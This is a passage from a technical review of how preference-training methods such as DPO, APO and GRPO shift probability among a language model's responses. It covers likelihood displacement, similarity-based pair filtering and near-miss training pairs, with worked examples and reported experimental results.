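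*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a dissertation that extends the earlier paper, gives evidence for this. In a toy model with 16 tokens, raising the probability of randomly chosen sequences made the distributions flatter. Raising some sequences and lowering others with equal strength made them more peaked, so the increases didn't cancel the decreases. Ren then trained a language model with SFT followed by DPO and tracked many kinds of response. During DPO, even responses unrelated to the training data quickly became less likely. The probability was moving to sequences made up of the model's most likely token at each position. These sequences needn't be sensible text, and the trained models sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase.

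The effect also gets worse as training makes the rejected responses unlikely. DPO's weighting is supposed to fade as this happens. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, finds that the weighting often doesn't fade enough for "easy negatives", the rejected responses that the model already avoids.

### Likelihood displacement

Squeezing describes what happens in a model where each token has its own logit. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied the additional effects of shared representations. They call it "likelihood displacement" when preferred responses become less likely while the training loss falls. They consider it benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

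In their simplest experiment, each run trained a model with DPO on one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one pair of single-word answers. Researchers had previously attributed the drop in the preferred answer's probability to long responses or interference between training examples, but neither can be the cause here. The table gives the probability of the preferred word before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

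| Model | Training pair | Preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

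When the two words had opposite meanings, displacement was harmless. When they had similar meanings, probability went to the opposite answer.

A network turns the text so far into a hidden vector $h$, and the logit of each token $v$ is the dot product $w_v \cdot h$, where $w_v$ is the token's own vector. An update that favours $y^+$ over $y^-$ moves $h$ in the direction $w_{y^+} - w_{y^-}$, so every other token's logit rises or falls according to how well its vector aligns with that difference. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other removes what they share, and the remainder may point toward "Yes".

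In the loan example, suppose training changes only $h$ and each vector is a single number for how strongly the reply promises a loan: −1 for A, −2 for B, +2 for C and +1 for D. The table shows one step at a learning rate of 0.5 on two different pairs.

| | A | B | C | D | Promises (C and D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 70% |
| Prefer A to C | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2% |
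| Prefer A to B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 92% |

A and B both follow the rule, but A is slightly less cautious. Training on that difference makes the assistant promise loans.

Razin and colleagues also found displacement when they tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as better. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them. The chat models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. The responses were on-policy, so sampling from the model doesn't prevent this kind of displacement.

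To predict which pairs cause displacement, the team derived a similarity score from their theory. If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the sums of the hidden vectors at every position of the preferred and the rejected response, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = S^+ \cdot S^- - \lVert S^+\rVert^2$$

CHES stands for "centered hidden embedding similarity", and a higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. The team ranked the pairs in a public dataset by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups and less likely in the others, with larger drops at higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which an earlier study had proposed as a predictor, didn't predict these changes.

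In the refusal data, pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score high, and pairs with one of each tended to score low. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again.

Pass-or-fail labels would have excluded most of the harmful pairs. A developer using such labels pairs a refusal, which meets the specification, with a compliant answer, which doesn't, and so never trains the model on the difference between two refusals. The most alarming result about contrastive training therefore applies mainly to preference pairs.

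Later work has found displacement in other settings but hasn't agreed on a cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews the evidence and accepts that pairs of similar responses may contribute more than other pairs. It also cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at math and reasoning, where few responses are correct and displaced probability is likely to go to a wrong one. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead attributes displacement to the form of DPO's loss, which doesn't properly account for responses outside the dataset.

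In some reports of displacement, the preferred responses lose only part of the probability they gained earlier in training. *ACPO* (2026) tracked DPO's implicit reward, the scaled change in log-likelihood since the start of training, in a vision-language model. The reward for preferred responses rose at first and then declined to about +2, which means they were still more likely than before training. The reward for rejected responses fell to −25.

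### Do similar pairs help or harm?

Some research recommends training on near misses, though they should make bad training data if similar pairs cause displacement. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that two responses should differ only in what makes one better, because a contrastive loss trains the model on any difference between them. In their method, CLAIR, the model being trained writes an answer, GPT-4 Turbo improves it with as few changes as possible, and the revision becomes the preferred response.

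They compared CLAIR with three other ways of making preference pairs from the same 32,000 prompts, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each set of pairs. The table shows the average change in score over 18 checkpoints on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero is a loss that separately raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones.

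| Pairs | DPO, June version | APO-zero, June version | DPO, August version | APO-zero, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer and its revision (CLAIR) | −1.68 | +2.93 | +2.77 | +4.39 |
| Two of its own answers, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | +0.56 | +0.02 | +2.71 | +2.19 |
| Two answers from other models, already ranked | −0.74 | −1.99 | +2.85 | +1.26 |
| Own answer and a new answer from GPT-4 Turbo | −6.94 | −2.72 | −4.40 | −12.02 |

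CLAIR with APO-zero was the best combination. The paper's headline gain of 7.65 points comes from the best single checkpoint on the June version, so the averages are a fairer measure. The last row suggests that the revisions helped because they stayed close to the original, not just because a stronger model wrote them. The rejected answers contributed too, since SFT on the revisions alone gained only 0.92 points on the August version.

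In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with even more similar pairs. To train models to call software tools correctly, they had a language model insert one typical mistake into each correct call. In one example, the wrong call differs from the right one only by an extra argument, `"n": 4`. When they trained on these pairs with DPO, the gradient nearly vanished and the likelihood of the correct calls fell along with that of the wrong ones.

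They attribute the vanishing gradient to the near-equal likelihoods of the two calls. That can't be the whole reason, because two equally likely responses can have very different gradients, and DPO's weight is at half its maximum, not zero, when the gap between their log-likelihoods is the same as in the reference model. The model may simply have quickly learned to tell the calls apart. The fall in the correct call's likelihood is easier to explain, because after the calls diverge, the loss raises and lowers the probabilities of the same tokens in almost identical contexts, which leaves little to keep that likelihood from falling.

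Cui and colleagues switched to KTO, which raised Llama-3-8B's average score for choosing the right tool and arguments from 48.3 to 69.6. They give no scores for DPO and didn't try SFT on the correct calls alone, so it's unclear how badly DPO failed or how much the wrong calls contributed. KTO had a large lead over Qwen-based models that others had trained to use tools, but only at the smallest size.

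These results conflict less than they seem to. With plain DPO, CLAIR's revised pairs were no better than ranked answers on one version of the test and clearly worse on the other. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also saw the rewards of preferred responses rise and then fall under DPO on every dataset, including CLAIR. The revised pairs helped only with a loss that explicitly raises the probability of the preferred response.

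The pairs were also similar in different ways. CLAIR's revisions changed about 1,100 characters on average and shared only slightly more of their words with the original than two independent answers from the same model did (43% against 39%). The tool calls differed in a few tokens. The two refusals may have been worded quite differently, but the model represented them similarly, and the difference between them had nothing to do with safety. A near miss such as "The bank will review your application and approve it" is a good teaching example because it differs from A only in what the rule forbids. Training on it still requires a loss that keeps A's likelihood from falling.

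### How the role of the penalty changes

Most of this evidence comes from single updates or from penalties used alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tried to separate the effect of the penalty from everything else over a whole training run. They took the finished model's responses to new prompts and treated them as the "endpoint" of training. Then they went back to each saved checkpoint and calculated whether the negative term was moving the model toward those responses or away from them:

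$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{-}(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the SFT loss on the endpoint responses and $\mathcal{L}^-$ is the negative term. A positive $\delta$ means a small step on the negative term makes the endpoint responses more likely. Because gradients add, the same calculation works for the positive term.

| Method | Negative term early in training | Negative term late in training |
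|---|---|---|
| NPO (penalties only, to make a model forget text) | Toward the endpoint | Toward the endpoint |
| DPO, prompts like the training data | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| DPO, prompts from a different dataset | Away | Toward the endpoint |
| PPO and GRPO | Away | Away |

When trained with penalties alone, the model moved steadily in one direction, consistent with Zhu and colleagues' account. In DPO, the positive term drove most of the change on familiar prompts. On prompts from a different dataset, the positive term drove most of the change at first and the negative term did later. In PPO and GRPO, the negative term consistently worked against the positive one. The team takes this as a sign that penalties keep the model exploring instead of settling on answers it has already found.

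Moving away from the endpoint isn't necessarily bad, because the final responses are only where training ended up, not a standard of quality. The researchers tested this by removing DPO's negative term early in training and, separately, its positive term late in training. Each term was pushing the model away from the endpoint at that stage, yet removing it lowered the model's win rate. The models in the DPO and PPO analyses had fewer than 3 billion parameters, so the timing may differ in larger ones.

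### Keeping probability on good responses

The usual remedy for displacement is to add an SFT term on the preferred response, which lowers the probability of every alternative, including those that appear in no pair. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised the refusal rate further. DPOP, another variant of DPO, strengthens the upward push on the preferred response by up to 50 times when that response's probability is in danger of falling. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that its own method, MixDPO, consistently beat both DPOP and DPO with an SFT term on Llama-3-8B. An SFT term can also hurt performance when displacement isn't a problem, as in Sarangi and Sinha's experiment, where it removed most of the gain from a well-chosen margin.

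**Anchored objectives.** DPO's loss falls if both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. APO fixes the direction of each. With $r^+$ and $r^-$ as the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected response, and $\sigma$ as the logistic function, its two versions are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r^+) + \sigma(r^-) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r^+) - \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

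APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Apart from a constant, it is KTO applied to a pair with the reference point fixed at zero. APO-down lowers the probability of the rejected response at first, then lowers both as the gap between them widens. APO-down suits a model that already writes better answers than the "preferred" ones in its data. It did best on the answers from other models, about 80% of which came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On CLAIR's revisions, which were better than the model's own answers, it lowered the June score by 5.22 points. The choice is usually easier with pass-or-fail labels, because a developer generally wants satisfactory responses to become more likely.

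Anchoring didn't rescue every dataset. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answers from scratch, SFT beat all the contrastive losses, APO included.

DPO's formula is derived from a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) changes that penalty. The penalty is the average of a function $f(t)$, where $t$ is the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability under the reference model. The paper proves that a loss can resist displacement only if $f$ has its minimum at $t = 1$ or above, though this condition may not be sufficient. DPO's function, $t\log t$, doesn't meet it because its minimum is at about 0.37. A new loss that meets the condition reduced displacement and stayed competitive with DPO, but most of the tests used one model and one dataset.

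Filtering pairs by CHES needs only one pass over the data and no change to the loss, but in the refusal experiment it discarded at least 85% of the pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* argues against discarding difficult pairs and instead trains on them in a planned order. For a developer with a specification, a natural first step is to remove pairs in which both responses have the same label, before considering similarity.

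**Weights that change during training.** Wang and colleagues turned their findings into a version of DPO whose emphasis shifts gradually from the positive term to the negative one:

$$\mathcal{L} = 2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}^{+} + 2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^{-}$$

where $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 toward 1. For PPO and GRPO they keep the positive term fixed and vary only the strength of the negative one. These versions beat the originals on every model and task they tried, averaged over three runs, although each also had extra settings to tune. The DPO schedule is hard to square with the squeezing effect, which predicts that penalties do the most damage late in training. Ren's account would favour the reverse order.

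Weights can also vary between tokens. Ren describes NTHR, a method that weakens GRPO's penalty on a wrong answer at the tokens where the penalty would most reduce the likelihood of right answers. NTHR raised average scores on five math benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points for models of up to 3 billion parameters. In the one setting where Ren also reports training on right answers alone, that training scored 39.8, compared with 41.1 for GRPO and 41.9 for NTHR.

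If the main danger is penalising responses that the model no longer gives, a developer can stop penalising them. Suppose training on a fixed dataset has brought the bank's model to 0.30 for A, 0.15 for B, 0.02 for C and 0.53 for D. The data still consists mostly of flat promises, and another penalty on the log-likelihood of C would now raise only the probability of D. Dropping C from the data has almost no effect on the quality of the model's replies, because the model hardly ever gives that one. GRPO already does something similar for single tokens in failed responses, ignoring those whose probability has fallen below a set fraction of its old value. Collecting failures on-policy, by sampling new responses from the current model, goes further because it directs the penalty at D, the failure the model now gives most often.

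Ren tested an approach for fixed datasets that takes less compute. The model goes through SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses, which makes the rejected ones likely again before DPO penalises them. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one that had imitated only the preferred responses, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. For the bank, this would mean teaching the assistant to promise loans and relying on DPO to undo it. Ren recommends the method only when the rejected responses are slightly worse than the preferred ones. When the rejected responses are harmful, Ren suggests SFT on a varied set of good responses instead.
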